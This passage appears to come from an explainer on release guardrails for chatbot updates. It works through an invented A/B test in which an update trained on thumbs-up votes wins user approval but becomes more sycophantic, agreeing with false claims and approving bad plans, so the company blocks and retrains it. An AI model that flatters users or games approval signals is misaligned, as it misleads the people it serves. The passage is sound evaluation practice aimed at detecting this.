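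A rule of "no significant fall in accuracy" would have the same weakness as Copilot's guardrails, because a small audit can miss real harm. A stricter rule is to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and require the whole confidence interval to stay within it. The company then has to collect enough data to show that the change is safe.

### A worked release decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has trained a chatbot update partly on thumbs votes, which made its tone warmer. The company gives the current version to 400,000 users and the update to another 400,000 for 28 days. Before starting, it sets two targets and two guardrails. Thumbs-up votes and return visits should rise. Correctness must not fall by more than 1.5 percentage points, and sycophancy must not rise by more than 1.5 points.

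To measure correctness, the company randomly picks 7,500 people in each arm who asked a factual question in their first message, before either version had answered. Experts grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. With this many answers, an update that changes nothing has about an 80% chance of passing the guardrail.

The sycophancy test is offline. Both versions answer the same 2,000 prompts, in which a user states something false or asks for approval of a bad plan. Graders count how often each version agrees with the false statement or approves the plan.

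| Measure | Sample | Current | Update | Change in points (95% interval) | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up share (first vote per user) | 12,000 voters per arm | 78.0% | 80.5% | +2.5 (1.5 to 3.5) | Interval above 0 | Met |
| Returned in week four | 400,000 users per arm | 40.0% | 40.5% | +0.5 (0.3 to 0.7) | Interval above 0 | Met |
| Correct answers | 7,500 answers per arm | 88.0% | 87.0% | −1.0 (−2.1 to 0.1) | Interval above −1.5 | Failed |
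| Sycophantic answers | The same 2,000 prompts | 8.0% | 11.0% | +3.0 (1.8 to 4.2) | Interval below +1.5 | Failed |

The interval for sycophancy accounts for the fact that both versions answered the same prompts. On 100 prompts only the update was sycophantic, and on 40 only the current version was.

The company does not release the update, although the product manager is right that users clearly prefer it and that the fall in correctness isn't statistically significant. The audit can't rule out a fall of two percentage points, which would mean 20,000 more wrong answers in every million, and the rise in sycophancy exceeds the limit even at the low end of its interval. The higher votes and return rate can't offset this, because flattery could have caused them. OpenAI promised to follow a similar rule after its GPT-4o rollback.

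If the correctness guardrail had been the only one to fail, grading more answers would have been the right response. A new sample of 30,000 answers per arm would narrow the interval to about half a point on either side.

The company next compares the result with 60 earlier tests, mostly of bug fixes and speed improvements. In those tests, after correction for shared noise, each extra point of thumbs-up share was associated with a 0.2-point gain in correctness. At that rate, this update should have raised correctness by 0.5 points, but the upper end of the audit's interval is only 0.1. The relationship probably doesn't hold for changes of tone.

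A breakdown of the votes supports the same conclusion. In each arm, 4,800 voters had opened with a message about code or spreadsheets, where they could check the result. Their thumbs-up share rose by only 0.3 points (−1.3 to 1.9), compared with 4.0 points (2.7 to 5.3) among the other 7,200.

The engineers therefore retrain the update without the thumbs reward and repeat all four measurements on the new version, with new users and new sycophancy prompts. The company also records the blocked update as its first long test of a change in tone, and stops using votes to judge such changes until it has more long tests of them.
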